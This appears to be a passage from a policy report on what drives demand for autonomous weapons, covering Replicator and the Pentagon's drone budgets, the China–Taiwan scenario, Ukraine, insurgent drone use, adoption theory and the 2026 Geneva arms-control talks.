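*The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, is one of the fullest statements of the case. China has the world's largest navy by number of ships, the largest aviation force in Asia and overlapping air defences. The report cites wargames in which the United States could lose dozens of ships, including its aircraft carriers in the region, and run out of long-range munitions within a week. American officials often say that China wants to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, but this is not a prediction that it will invade.

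General David Berger, who led the US Marine Corps until 2023, had reached a similar view by about 2018. He said at a panel, published as the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), that China could build weapons faster than the United States and that the American lead in technology was shrinking. He called autonomy "a way to make yourself bigger than you are," and wanted to use it to spread people over a larger area, not to replace them. The Belfer Center adds that machines needing fewer people would be easier to place close to China.

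Distance matters most for the choice of target, because ships move. A drone flying 500 kilometres at 200 kilometres an hour takes two and a half hours to arrive. In that time, a ship that can travel at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 125 kilometres of its old position, an area of about 49,000 square kilometres. If the link works, an operator can send the drone an update. If China jams the link, the drone has to search by itself, and it counts as an autonomous weapon under the American test unless the operator chose that particular ship and the software can recognize it.

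A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour would have only about 2,400 square kilometres to search. Speed can therefore partly substitute for autonomy, and a force that buys cheap, slow drones to have more of them has a greater need for software that can find the target.

The aircraft that served in Afghanistan and Iraq would be poorly suited to a war with China. The Reaper could circle slowly under satellite control because the Taliban had almost no means of shooting it down. Air-defence vehicles in Libya easily shot down Turkey's comparable TB2, and the Houthis in Yemen, whose defences are far weaker than China's, have shot down many Reapers. Berger said of a force equipped with F-35 fighters that its ability to control the air even locally "was vanishing pretty quickly". A Reaper could still watch for ships from outside the range of Chinese missiles, but it could not circle over the battlefield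 as it did in Afghanistan.

### Replicator promised thousands

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of uncrewed systems within two years. The systems would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), Hicks wanted to overcome China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. The plan also aimed to make China spend more on shooting down each drone than the drone cost.

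Replicator's budget was small for such an aim. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other programs, obtained $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025. Replicator's known purchases included two loitering munitions, the Switchblade 600 and the Altius-600, along with small reconnaissance drones, uncrewed boats and interceptors. The program also hired seven companies to write software for autonomy and command.

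By the deadline, the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of systems. T.S. Allen, who ran the first phase until mid-2025, gave that figure at Brookings and said thousands more were on contract. An official at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that led the effort, also spoke of "hundreds" of Switchblades, according to Defense Daily's *Hundreds Of Switchblades Delivered So Far In First Replicator Tranche*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number is classified, so outsiders depend on a few officials' statements. Responsible Statecraft contrasted the lower count with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement to Congress in June 2025 that the program was making "enormous strides" toward thousands.

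Aditi Kumar, a former deputy head of the Defense Innovation Unit, said at Brookings that the team had bet on some new designs that might not be ready in two years. It also spent heavily on software, because thousands of drones are of little use to a commander who can't direct them together. The Wall Street Journal reported less flattering reasons in an investigation summarized by DroneXL (2025). Several systems had repeatedly failed in tests, and the newspaper's sources said that drones from different manufacturers had struggled to work together in a Pacific exercise once they were out of their operator's sight.

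The Switchblade is the most revealing purchase. It costs around $100,000, and soldiers normally choose its target through its camera. The Journal reported that an analysis by an Army intelligence centre suggested it would be vulnerable to jamming. The manufacturer said its newer version coped much better, but the Army declined it because waiting would have delayed deliveries. Supporters had justified the program partly by Chinese jamming, but under a deadline the demand for numbers was stronger than the demand for autonomy.

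### From $226 million to $54 billion

In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) within Special Operations Command. The group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

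That percentage exaggerates the change in demand. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brought together "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance, and that the group would have up to five years to spend the money. Spread evenly over five years, that is about $11 billion a year. ExecutiveGov puts the whole request for drones and defences against them at more than $74 billion, three times the 2026 level. That is still a large increase, but it measures demand better than the growth of one office that took over other offices' work.

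Only $1 billion of the group's money was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The Pentagon's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists this money as "Drone Dominance", Hegseth's initiative to buy small drones in bulk, and divides the $53.6 billion as follows.

| Part of the request | What it would pay for | $ billion | Share |
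|---|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases | Drones and other uncrewed machines for air, sea and land | 16.9 | 31% |
| Counter-drone | Interceptors and other defences at more than 250 sites | 14.4 | 27% |
| Contested logistics | Leased sites, container platforms and transport | 13.5 | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | Software that lets machines work together | 4.5 | 8% |
| Force generation | Operators, exercises and maintenance | 4.3 | 8% |

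No budget line is specifically for autonomous targeting. Logistics and force generation, which make up a third of the total, would be just as useful for a fleet of remotely piloted drones. The software line covers "intent-based tasking", in which a commander gives machines a goal instead of step-by-step instructions. That could extend to choosing targets, but the public description does not mention target selection.

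The counter-drone line may well include weapons that can fire by themselves, since seconds matter and the targets are machines. The purchase line emphasizes small aerial drones, including one-way attack drones. In Ukraine, pilots choose the targets of most such drones, and many of the drones have no guidance software.

Autonomous targeting could therefore account for at most two-thirds of the request, and only if every drone, every defensive weapon and all the software had it. The true share is almost certainly much lower, but the public documents do not allow an estimate because further details are classified. Under the request, spending on software for autonomy would be about a quarter of spending on the machines. The Pentagon separately sought $46 billion for AI computing, partly to support intelligence and operations staff, which was ten times as much as it sought for collaborative autonomy.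 The budget gives clearer evidence of American demand for AI that analyzes information than for weapons that choose their own targets.

### What Congress did with the request

By November the reconciliation money looked unlikely to arrive. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reported on 23 November that Chris Coons, the leading Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, thought Congress was "out of time" for one. Congress had not yet agreed on the regular budget either.

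The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill, *Defense, 2027*, would put more drone money into that regular budget: $3 billion for the group, spread across the armed services, and $2 billion for a task force that defends against drones. The $3 billion is about a twentieth of what the Pentagon wanted from reconciliation, but 13 times the group's entire 2026 budget.

The Senate Appropriations Committee objected more to the method of funding than to drones. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee argues that lasting programs need steady annual money and points out that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it.

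The committee was much more willing to pay for missiles than for a fleet of drones that the Pentagon had described only in outline. The Pentagon had asked for $43.4 billion in one-time money to start multiyear missile contracts, and the senators provided $40.6 billion, about 93 percent, in the regular budget. These contracts are for established weapons such as Tomahawk cruise missiles and Patriot interceptors, which would be useful against China and which American forces were short of after the operations of 2026.

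### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) counts it as the military's twelfth combatant command. Hegseth's stated reason was that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (quoted in Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Three months earlier he had put uncrewed systems under a single portfolio manager (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

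A Pentagon team called Project Agincourt is planning the Autonomous Warfare Command. A memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January for nominating the commander and a start date of 1 October 2027 for operations, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new combatant command needs authority from Congress. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

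The approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange". Hegseth named the project after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army in armour. His comparison is about cheap weapons beating expensive ones, not autonomy, so the command's name is weak evidence that the Pentagon wants weapons to choose targets. Its creation is better evidence that senior officials want many more uncrewed machines and think the existing services are too slow to buy them.

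### What is known about China

China's demand is harder to judge because its armed forces publish much less about what they buy. Its 2019 defence white paper predicted that "intelligent" warfare, in which AI plays a much larger part, was on the horizon. This prediction indicates a general direction but does not show that the Chinese military has ordered weapons that select their own targets. The clearest evidence that it has such a weapon is its much earlier purchase of Israel's radar-hunting Harpy.

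China has also sold armed drones to countries fighting insurgents. Iraq flew one of them, the CH-4, a remotely piloted aircraft similar to the Predator, against Islamic State. These sales reflect what those buyers wanted and reveal little about China's plans for Taiwan.

The rest is mostly inference. Goncharuk (2025) writes in *Chasing True AI Autonomy* that Russia and China are already fielding increasingly autonomous systems, but his examples come from the war in Ukraine and none is Chinese. The Belfer Center expects American purchases to prompt Chinese ones, in a race that may favour Beijing because its drone industry is larger and cheaper. It also expects Chinese guns, jammers and directed-energy weapons to make American drones less effective. China has the industry to build autonomous weapons in large numbers, but that does not show it has done so.

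China might need autonomy less than the United States does because it is closer to Taiwan. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so Chinese drones could take off from home and reach Taiwan within an hour or so, while many American ones would have to come from much farther away. A shorter flight gives ships less time to move and makes it easier to keep a relay aircraft overhead. American and Taiwanese jamming would still threaten the link, so China could want terminal guidance for the same reasons as Ukraine and Russia. This argument is based on geography, not Chinese documents, and Chinese planners may see the matter differently.

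### Other reasons to buy

Companies that make autonomous systems have a commercial interest in the expected war. Goncharuk, who runs one, urges the Pentagon to reward "genuine autonomy" in its purchases. But officials have also courted industry. Kumar said that Replicator took risks on new firms partly to build up manufacturing, and more than 30 companies had won contracts by the end of 2024. The Pentagon calls its largest Drone Dominance budget line "Asset Purchases and Industrial Demand Signal", and it planned heavy buying at first, followed by smaller orders to keep production lines open. The wish to build an industry helps explain the size of the request but not why the products should be autonomous, since remotely piloted drones would also keep factories busy.

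The war in Ukraine is a stronger alternative explanation. The Congressional Research Service reports that Replicator drew on that war, and Allen joined the program out of frustration that Ukraine's battlefield was full of drones while American bases had hardly any. When the Pentagon chose more Replicator systems, General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, cited Ukraine in a release from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps plan the Pentagon's forces, told DefenseScoop (2026) that American forces had to learn from the fighting between drones in Ukraine.

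The Pentagon's purchases look more like imitation than preparation for a war in the Pacific. Small reconnaissance drones and a munition with a range of roughly 40 kilometres suit a land front. Allen's best day on Replicator came when an Army brigade commander reported that the drones had been among his most lethal weapons in exercises. Hegseth had just seen that commander's drones in Poland.

But in 2019, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Berger was already planning to use more robotics against China. Worry about China seems to have created the demand, and the war in Ukraine seems to have influenced the choice of machines. That war is also between armies that jam each other, so demand for machines like those used there still comes from peer conflict.

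Some of the money is also for campaigns already under way. Southern Command, which runs American operations in Latin America, is setting up its own autonomous warfare command with DAWG's help. Its spokesperson told Task & Purpose that the resources would help in "countering narcoterrorism". That work is close to counterinsurgency, although a command that patrols for smugglers may mainly want drones that watch large areas. The request also came less than eight weeks after the war with Iran began. Benjamin Jensen, an analyst at CSIS, described Iranian drones costing $100,000 destroying radars worth millions. Such losses are a good reason to spend $14.4 billion on defences even if China never attacks Taiwan.

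Current wars can also take money away from preparing for a future one. Rogers said that any smaller reconciliation bill would have to fill the "hole in the defense budget" left by operations in Venezuela and Iran. If so, the bill would cover those costs before it funded preparation for a war with China.

### Whether it would work over open water

Goncharuk reports that sceptics doubt autonomous drones would function well over the Pacific, arguing that there are no landmarks to navigate by and that twilight, fog and heavy rain defeat the software. He replies that jamming and the shortage of pilots make autonomy necessary, which is a reason to want it but doesn't show that it works.

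The lack of landmarks at sea makes navigation harder, but finding a moving ship is a much bigger problem. A drone that loses satellite navigation over land can compare the ground with stored images. Over the sea it has to estimate its position from its own movement, and the errors build up. If they reached 1 percent of the distance flown, the drone would be 5 kilometres off course after 500 kilometres. The ship in the earlier example could have moved 125 kilometres while the drone flew that far. A drone attacking targets on land would have landmarks again once it reached the coast.

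Range and weather are harder to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service questions whether Replicator's systems can fly far enough for the Pacific or cope with its weather, and in 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general began examining whether the program could meet such needs. The Journal's sources said the Navy had bought hundreds of uncrewed boats not designed for complex, long-range missions in the Pacific. At a demonstration in California in August 2025, one boat's rudder failed and it drifted away, while software on several others misidentified objects or missed them. Some participants called the event a success, and Kumar argues that tests are meant to bring out failures. Allen expects the Navy to have the world's largest fleet of uncrewed surface vessels by the late 2020s.

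The Belfer Center, in a report whose chronology runs to December 2024, judged the fully autonomous weapons that planners imagine for Taiwan to be at least five years from maturity. It counts only machines that carry out whole missions without people, a much stricter standard than the American test, which Harpy met decades ago. AI has advanced quickly since the report, but some of the obstacles it lists are limits of hardware and data. Batteries limit how far a small machine can go with a powerful computer on board, and American forces have few real images of Chinese units fighting a large war to train the software on.

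Software can recognize a warship on open water more easily than a fighter in a village, and Brimstone's trial against small boats succeeded as early as 2013. But this helps only if China starts the kind of war that planners have in mind. The Belfer Center considers a blockade more likely than an invasion. In a blockade, China's coast guard and maritime militia, many of whose crews work from fishing boats, would put pressure on Taiwan without firing. The center expects American leaders to keep autonomous weapons out of such a crisis, except perhaps for advanced mines, because a mistake could start the war they were trying to prevent. An American commander would have to tell militia boats from ordinary fishing boats, much as pilots in Afghanistan had to tell an insurgent's pickup from a farmer's.

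## The cases compared, and who deploys first

Armies in the seven cases lacked different things, and they automated different tasks as a result.

| Section | Kind of war | What was scarce | What machines took over | Who paid | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A British missile built for Soviet tanks | Expected war with the Soviet Union, then counterinsurgency | Safe time near the target; later, certainty about who was in a vehicle | Finding and hitting armour; later, only hitting it | Britain | Set the search area; later, chose each target and guided the missile by laser |
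| American counterterrorism drones and Project Maven | Counterinsurgency, then war with Iran | Analysts' time | Spotting objects in video, then proposing targets | United States | Checked targets, approved attacks and fired |
| Turkey's Kargu drone | Counterterrorism; reported in Libya's civil war | A light, accurate weapon for small units | Navigation, recognition and the final dive | Turkey, then foreign buyers | Confirmed each target, by the maker's account |
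| Azerbaijan's loitering munitions | War with a neighbour | Combat aircraft | Flight to the area and the final dive | Azerbaijan, from oil and gas income | Chose most or all targets on a screen |
| Ukraine and Russia | Peer conflict | Working radio links and trained crews | The last few hundred metres of the flight | Both governments, and Ukraine's allies | Marked the target, with a few exceptions |
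| Gaza | Counterinsurgency on the scale of a conventional war | Known targets | Proposing people and buildings to attack | Israel | Approved each target, reportedly sometimes in seconds |
| The United States and China | Expected peer conflict | Ships and munitions close to China | Little so far; software to coordinate drones | United States, though Congress has not granted most of the request | Choose the targets of most drones bought so far |

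### Autonomy in the weapon

If peer conflict drives demand for autonomy in the weapon itself, armies that expect such a war should want weapons that can finish an attack on their own, and armies fighting insurgents should have little use for them. Britain fits both predictions. It ordered a self-guiding missile to fight the Soviet Union, then paid to modify it so that a person could guide it in Afghanistan. Ukraine and Russia also fit, since jamming pushed both towards terminal guidance.

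Azerbaijan fits poorly with the view that peer conflict drives demand for autonomy. It fought an army with tanks, radars and jammers, yet its remotely piloted TB2 drones did most of the documented damage, because Armenia could rarely hit them or break their control links. The Pentagon is also a difficult case for this view. Officials justified the Replicator program partly by citing Chinese jamming, then bought a munition whose operator normally picks the target through a camera.

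Fibre-optic drones weaken the claim further. They now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026). The Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, but it has turned to cables in the war where the case for autonomy should be strongest.

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, made the same choice against Israel in 2026. Israel could jam the group's radios, which is the problem that peer conflict is supposed to create. *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (Stracquadanio, 2026) cites a military expert close to the group who estimates that each drone costs $300 to $400. Hezbollah seems to build them locally from 3D-printed parts and civilian electronics.

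In most counterinsurgencies the government has the jammers, so its drones keep their links while the insurgents' drones may lose theirs. Whose drones lose their links, and whether a cable would restore the connection, is therefore a better guide to demand for autonomy than the type of war.

### Software that proposes targets

Two good cases support the claim that counterinsurgency drives demand for target-proposing software. Project Maven began with video from the campaign against Islamic State, and Israel's Lavender scored people in Gaza. But American forces later used Maven on a much larger scale against Iran, and Ukraine developed Delta while fighting Russia. The air-defence network SAGE did similar work in the 1950s, when the expected enemy was the Soviet air force.

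In all these wars, staff had more information than they could sort in the time available. Fighting an irregular enemy plausibly creates a narrower demand for software that infers from records who belongs to an armed group. The evidence for this depends heavily on one army's choices, because Gaza is the only one of the seven cases with a well-documented program of this kind. That war was also closer to a conventional one than most counterinsurgencies are.

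Kargu fits neither claim. Turkey was fighting irregular groups, and it bought a drone that could recognize and home in on targets rather than a program that lists them.

The seven cases are also biased, because each involves an army that automated something or planned to, which leaves out counterinsurgencies in which armies saw no need for such software. Timing may mislead too, because image recognition became good enough for Maven around 2017, when American forces were fighting Islamic State. If it had matured five years later, its first users would probably have used it to look for Russian tanks.

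### Counting the buyers

Statistical studies avoid part of this bias by including countries that bought nothing. In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) compiled the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones and found that countries facing terrorism or territorial disputes were more likely to seek them. This gives some support to both explanations of demand, since territorial disputes are between states and most terrorists belong to irregular groups.

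Threats explained only part of the pattern. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programs, and the researchers think their reasons differed. Technological capacity strongly predicted whether a state obtained the most sophisticated drones.

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, focused on armed drones from 1994 to 2019. They used time-series data, which track countries from year to year, to test whether a factor began to matter at a particular time. They again found causes other than terrorism and other security threats. Regime type had no significant effect up to 2010, but from 2011 non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones. States that sought status were also more likely to pursue them.

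Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann attribute the change after 2010 to China, which had begun to export armed drones. Their article *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020) counts 18 countries that obtained armed drones from 2011 to 2019. Only the United States, Britain and Israel had them before. According to the reprint in Majalla, 11 of the 18 bought from China, and nine of those 11 were not democracies when they first acquired the drones. The United States sold armed drones only to France in those years, because it followed a 1987 agreement that restricts exports of long-range missiles and large drones.

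By their estimate, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in this period. With only 18 buyers, a few purchases could change that ratio considerably. The finding about China is more reliable because the sales are on record. It also makes demand harder to infer from purchases, since a government may have wanted armed drones for years before anyone would sell them.

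Neither study can settle what creates demand for autonomy, because the researchers counted aircraft without recording what the software could do. A Predator counts as an armed drone although a crew decides every shot. Harpy, which can find and attack a radar by itself, apparently does not count, since China bought it in the 1990s but is missing from the researchers' list of countries with armed drones before 2011. Boulanin and Verbruggen recorded autonomous functions in their SIPRI dataset, but they catalogued existing systems and did not track each country's purchases over time.

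The data also stop in 2019, before Azerbaijan's victory and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann expected states to keep using drones against terrorists and domestic opponents, but did not expect drones to decide wars between states, because air defences could shoot them down. That was a fair judgement of aircraft like the Reaper, but they did not anticipate drones so cheap that an army can afford to lose most of them.

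CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) lists 633 transfers of military drones from 1995 to September 2023. Molly Campbell, who compiled it, writes that the American-led war on terror drove sales to the Middle East, which received 134 of the transfers. She found that loitering munitions, which had existed since the late 1980s, attracted significant international interest only after Azerbaijan's success in 2020.

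If Campbell is right, counterterrorism mainly increased sales of reusable drones with remote crews, while a war between states increased sales of more autonomous munitions. This would fit the peer-conflict explanation quite well. But sales records do not include the buyer's motive, and most loitering munitions still have an operator who picks the target. Azerbaijan's victory also drew buyers' attention to the remotely piloted TB2.

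### Why the inventor may not lead

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) argues that a technology's effect depends more on how armed forces adopt it than on who invents it. Its example is the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918 but at first saw as a way to launch spotter planes for its battleships. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields and changed naval warfare.

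According to adoption-capacity theory, an innovation spreads faster if it is cheap and requires little reorganization. Reorganization is hardest when it changes what a force regards as its main task or threatens the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force. The strongest militaries can be slow to change because their officers see little reason to disrupt an organization that is already ahead.

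Under this theory, terminal guidance should spread quickly, because adding a cheap module doesn't require changes to the pilot, the unit or the chain of command. In Ukraine it has spread more slowly than its makers forecast, partly because state approval has been slow. Software that proposes targets requires stored intelligence, computing power and new ways of working, which helps explain why Israel and the United States adopted it early.

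A weapon that chooses its own targets can be cheap and still hard to adopt, because commanders no longer decide what it attacks. If the theory is right, the first force to use such weapons widely will be the one whose commanders and lawyers object least, which is not necessarily the richest.

Horowitz also considered two possible sources of military AI. If it came mainly from civilian companies, other countries could copy it quickly and the first to adopt it would soon lose its lead. If it came from specialized defence research, the lead would last longer. Events since 2018 partly support each possibility. Russia has put cheap civilian computers into attack drones, while SkyFall trained its interceptor on combat recordings that a country at peace would struggle to collect.

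### Inventing, buying and using

States with strong arms industries invented most of these weapons, including Phalanx, Brimstone and Harpy, usually because they expected to face missiles or air defences. The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) names manufacturers in the United States, China, Turkey, Israel and Russia. The institute advocates limits on autonomous weapons, and its list includes STM and Elbit, which say that operators choose their drones' targets. The list is therefore better evidence of who can build autonomous weapons than of who uses them.

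Importers such as China and Azerbaijan bought some of these weapons early, and Azerbaijan was among the first to use loitering munitions in quantity. Buying them let Azerbaijan skip years of development, but it had to accept the Israeli manufacturers' decisions about the operator's role.

The first user of a weapon that chose human targets by itself is harder to identify. It may have been the Libyan government's side in 2020, if some readers' interpretation of the UN panel's report on Libya is correct. The clearest account is of the drone manufacturer's test near Bakhmut about four years later. Ukraine's fight for survival gave the company the opportunity to run that test, but Ukrainian rules did not allow the army to use such weapons routinely.

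Russia is not fighting for survival, yet it may have taken autonomy further than Ukraine has, with the V2U and the drones that hit Zaporizhzhia, so desperation is not a requirement. Both armies have had years of combat in which to collect images, examine each other's wreckage and replace designs that failed, which a country at peace cannot easily do.

Which countries lead in large-scale use depends on what the machine does. Israel used software to propose thousands of targets in Gaza in 2023, and the United States did something similar in Iran in 2026. Ukraine and Russia lead in terminal guidance. There is no public evidence that any force has used offensive weapons that search for their own targets on a comparable scale.

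Great powers preparing for war have the most money but also the most reason to wait. Replicator fell well short of its target, and American commanders can keep testing because no Chinese attack is imminent. The United States can move quickly once it is at war, as Maven's use against Iran showed, though Maven's staff had been working on the software for nine years by then.

In these cases, states that fight often and make their own weapons deploy first most consistently. Israel did so with Harpy and again with its targeting software, and Turkey quickly took Kargu from counterterrorism to Libya. But Ukraine or Russia seems more likely to be the first to make large-scale use of offensive weapons that choose their own targets, because they have the strongest reason to remove the pilot and already have the drones at the front.

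### Whether autonomy helps the weaker side

Several analysts of military technology, including T.X. Hammes, Paul Scharre and Sarah Kreps, expect autonomous weapons to favour weaker or poorer forces. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?* sets out their reasons. Cheap weapons matter more to a force that cannot afford expensive ones, and large numbers of them can overwhelm a few good defences. Insurgents may also tolerate errors that a government would not.

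Insurgents' targets are also easier to recognise, because software can identify an army's vehicles and bases far more easily than fighters among civilians. A drone programmed to attack any armoured vehicle would therefore be more useful to insurgents than to the government, which might be the only side that has them.

The same article gives reasons to expect the opposite. Wealthy governments could use machines to keep soldiers out of danger and watch smuggling routes, and they have the data storage and computing power to analyse what the machines record. Insurgents also depend on governments being slow to find defences. In the late 19th century, some French naval thinkers expected small torpedo boats to make large warships obsolete, but navies responded with nets, fast-firing guns and a new type of ship, the destroyer.

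The article makes no forecast, but the two sets of arguments apply to different kinds of automation. Software that proposes targets should favour governments over insurgents, because governments hold the phone records, video archives and trained staff it needs. Weapons that recognize military vehicles could favour insurgents, if insurgents can get the software and it works against real camouflage and decoys.

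### Armed groups still fly by hand

Armed groups have adopted drones very quickly. ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, counts 469 non-state groups that had attacked with drones in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025 (*What's driving conflict today*, 2025). In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The Colombian defence ministry counted 333 in 2025, so the increase is much more certain than the number of attacks.

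Mali is an example of a group learning to use drones. In September 2023 a quadcopter flown by JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, dropped two bombs on a rival militia, and neither exploded. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that JNIM had carried out 187 drone attacks by mid-November 2026, based on ACLED data obtained by Reuters. *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) gives an earlier count of at least 17 by October 2025. Attacks must have increased between the two counts, but the counts probably also include different things.

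Separatists in northern Mali told Reuters that Ukrainians had trained them in a 30-day course in 2023. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups. Dass reports that the separatists have since used fibre-optic drones, as Hezbollah has. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) reports that the Chin National Army in Myanmar has modified commercial drones to resist jamming.

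Pilots appear to fly nearly all of these drones. Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe a video in which a quadcopter "locks on" to a Russian military vehicle, which could mean terminal guidance but could equally mean that a pilot took aim. Insurgents have gained a great deal from remote control alone. Allen (2026) concludes in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* that accessible drones have given armed groups an advantage over African governments, although Dass counts at least 31 African states that have drones.

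Armed groups could probably build simple autonomous weapons. RUSI's *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* judges that they can already get the hardware, software and skills for a basic version, but that such weapons are often fragile. Paterson and Khalil are more cautious about the skills. They point out that anyone can buy a 3D printer and download a design, but developing autonomous navigation takes advanced coding and a place to test it.

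A failed attempt in Yemen supports the more cautious view. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that users in Houthi-held territory had tried to develop advanced missiles with its Claude model. They tested a guided rocket, but it failed, and they did not field a working weapon, according to the Associated Press's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026). The failure is weak evidence about drones, because a guided rocket is harder to build than a quadcopter that follows a truck.

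Armed groups may not have to develop their own technology. Chávez and Swed (2024), in *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, compared 998 armed groups active between 1995 and 2019 and found that ties to other groups were the strongest predictor of whether a group adopted drones. Groups sponsored by Iran, groups that attacked more intensively, and drug-trafficking groups were also more likely to adopt them.

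Autonomy could spread through the same ties. Guidance modules are cheap and easy to use, so a group with a friendly supplier could have terminal guidance long before it could write the software itself. Iran backs Hezbollah and the Houthis, and JNIM is allied with the Malian separatists. For now these groups need the modules less than Ukraine does, because many of the armies they attack have few jammers, and where jamming is heavy they can control their drones by cable.

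## Which limits could hold in each kind of war

Friendly suppliers could pass cheap guidance modules to armed groups, and Ukraine or Russia may soon use large numbers of weapons that choose their own targets. Whether any rule can restrain these forces depends largely on how much they would lose by obeying it.

### Why some limits last

A limit on a weapon is most likely to last if it puts a side at little disadvantage in battle, if others can detect a breach, and if each side gains from the other's restraint. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth (2022) take a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a CNAS paper on why some past limits worked and others failed. They weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible people find it, then ask whether states can agree on a clear line and check that others respect it. They think a ban on all military AI is unlikely to work but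 that narrower limits might.

In the Second World War, Germany and its European enemies largely kept poison gas off the battlefield. Both sides had stocks they could have used to retaliate, and troops would have recognized an attack at once. But the rules on submarines collapsed. Under a treaty of the 1930s, a submarine had to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Surfacing to do so exposed the submarine to guns and aircraft, so Germany soon abandoned the rule, and the United States abandoned it against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

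Revulsion at a weapon can sustain a limit on it even when the weapon is useful. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, however, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave. All five border Russia, and mines could help them slow an invasion. The ban had become a much greater military disadvantage for them than for countries that expected no war at home.

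A limit on autonomy that barely hinders an army in undefended airspace may prevent many of its strikes under jamming.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. On 4 September 2026 its expert group adopted a description of lethal autonomous weapons and a list of principles for using them. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, said the following week that this had taken 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

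An earlier draft by the same group, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), gives an idea of what such rules could contain. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target such a weapon may attack, how long and how widely it may search, and how many attacks it may make. They should use it only against military objects, and be able to switch it off in time or have it destroy or disable itself. Most of these measures are recommendations, and the draft's firm prohibitions mostly cover uses that would already break the laws of war.

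According to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained before the group adopted the text that it understood the description to depend on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Kargu would therefore count if its software could pick a target alone, even if its maker expects an operator to confirm each one. In den Bosch also distinguished between a particular formation that people have identified and a class of targets within which the machine decides what to hit. The American directive makes much the same distinction, so agreeing on a definition may be less of an obstacle than it once was.

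The final text was weaker than many states had hoped. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Campaigners cited in World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* objected that the text does not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people.

In November a review conference had to decide what to do with it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that about 100 states supported binding rules and that the United States,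 Russia and Israel opposed them.

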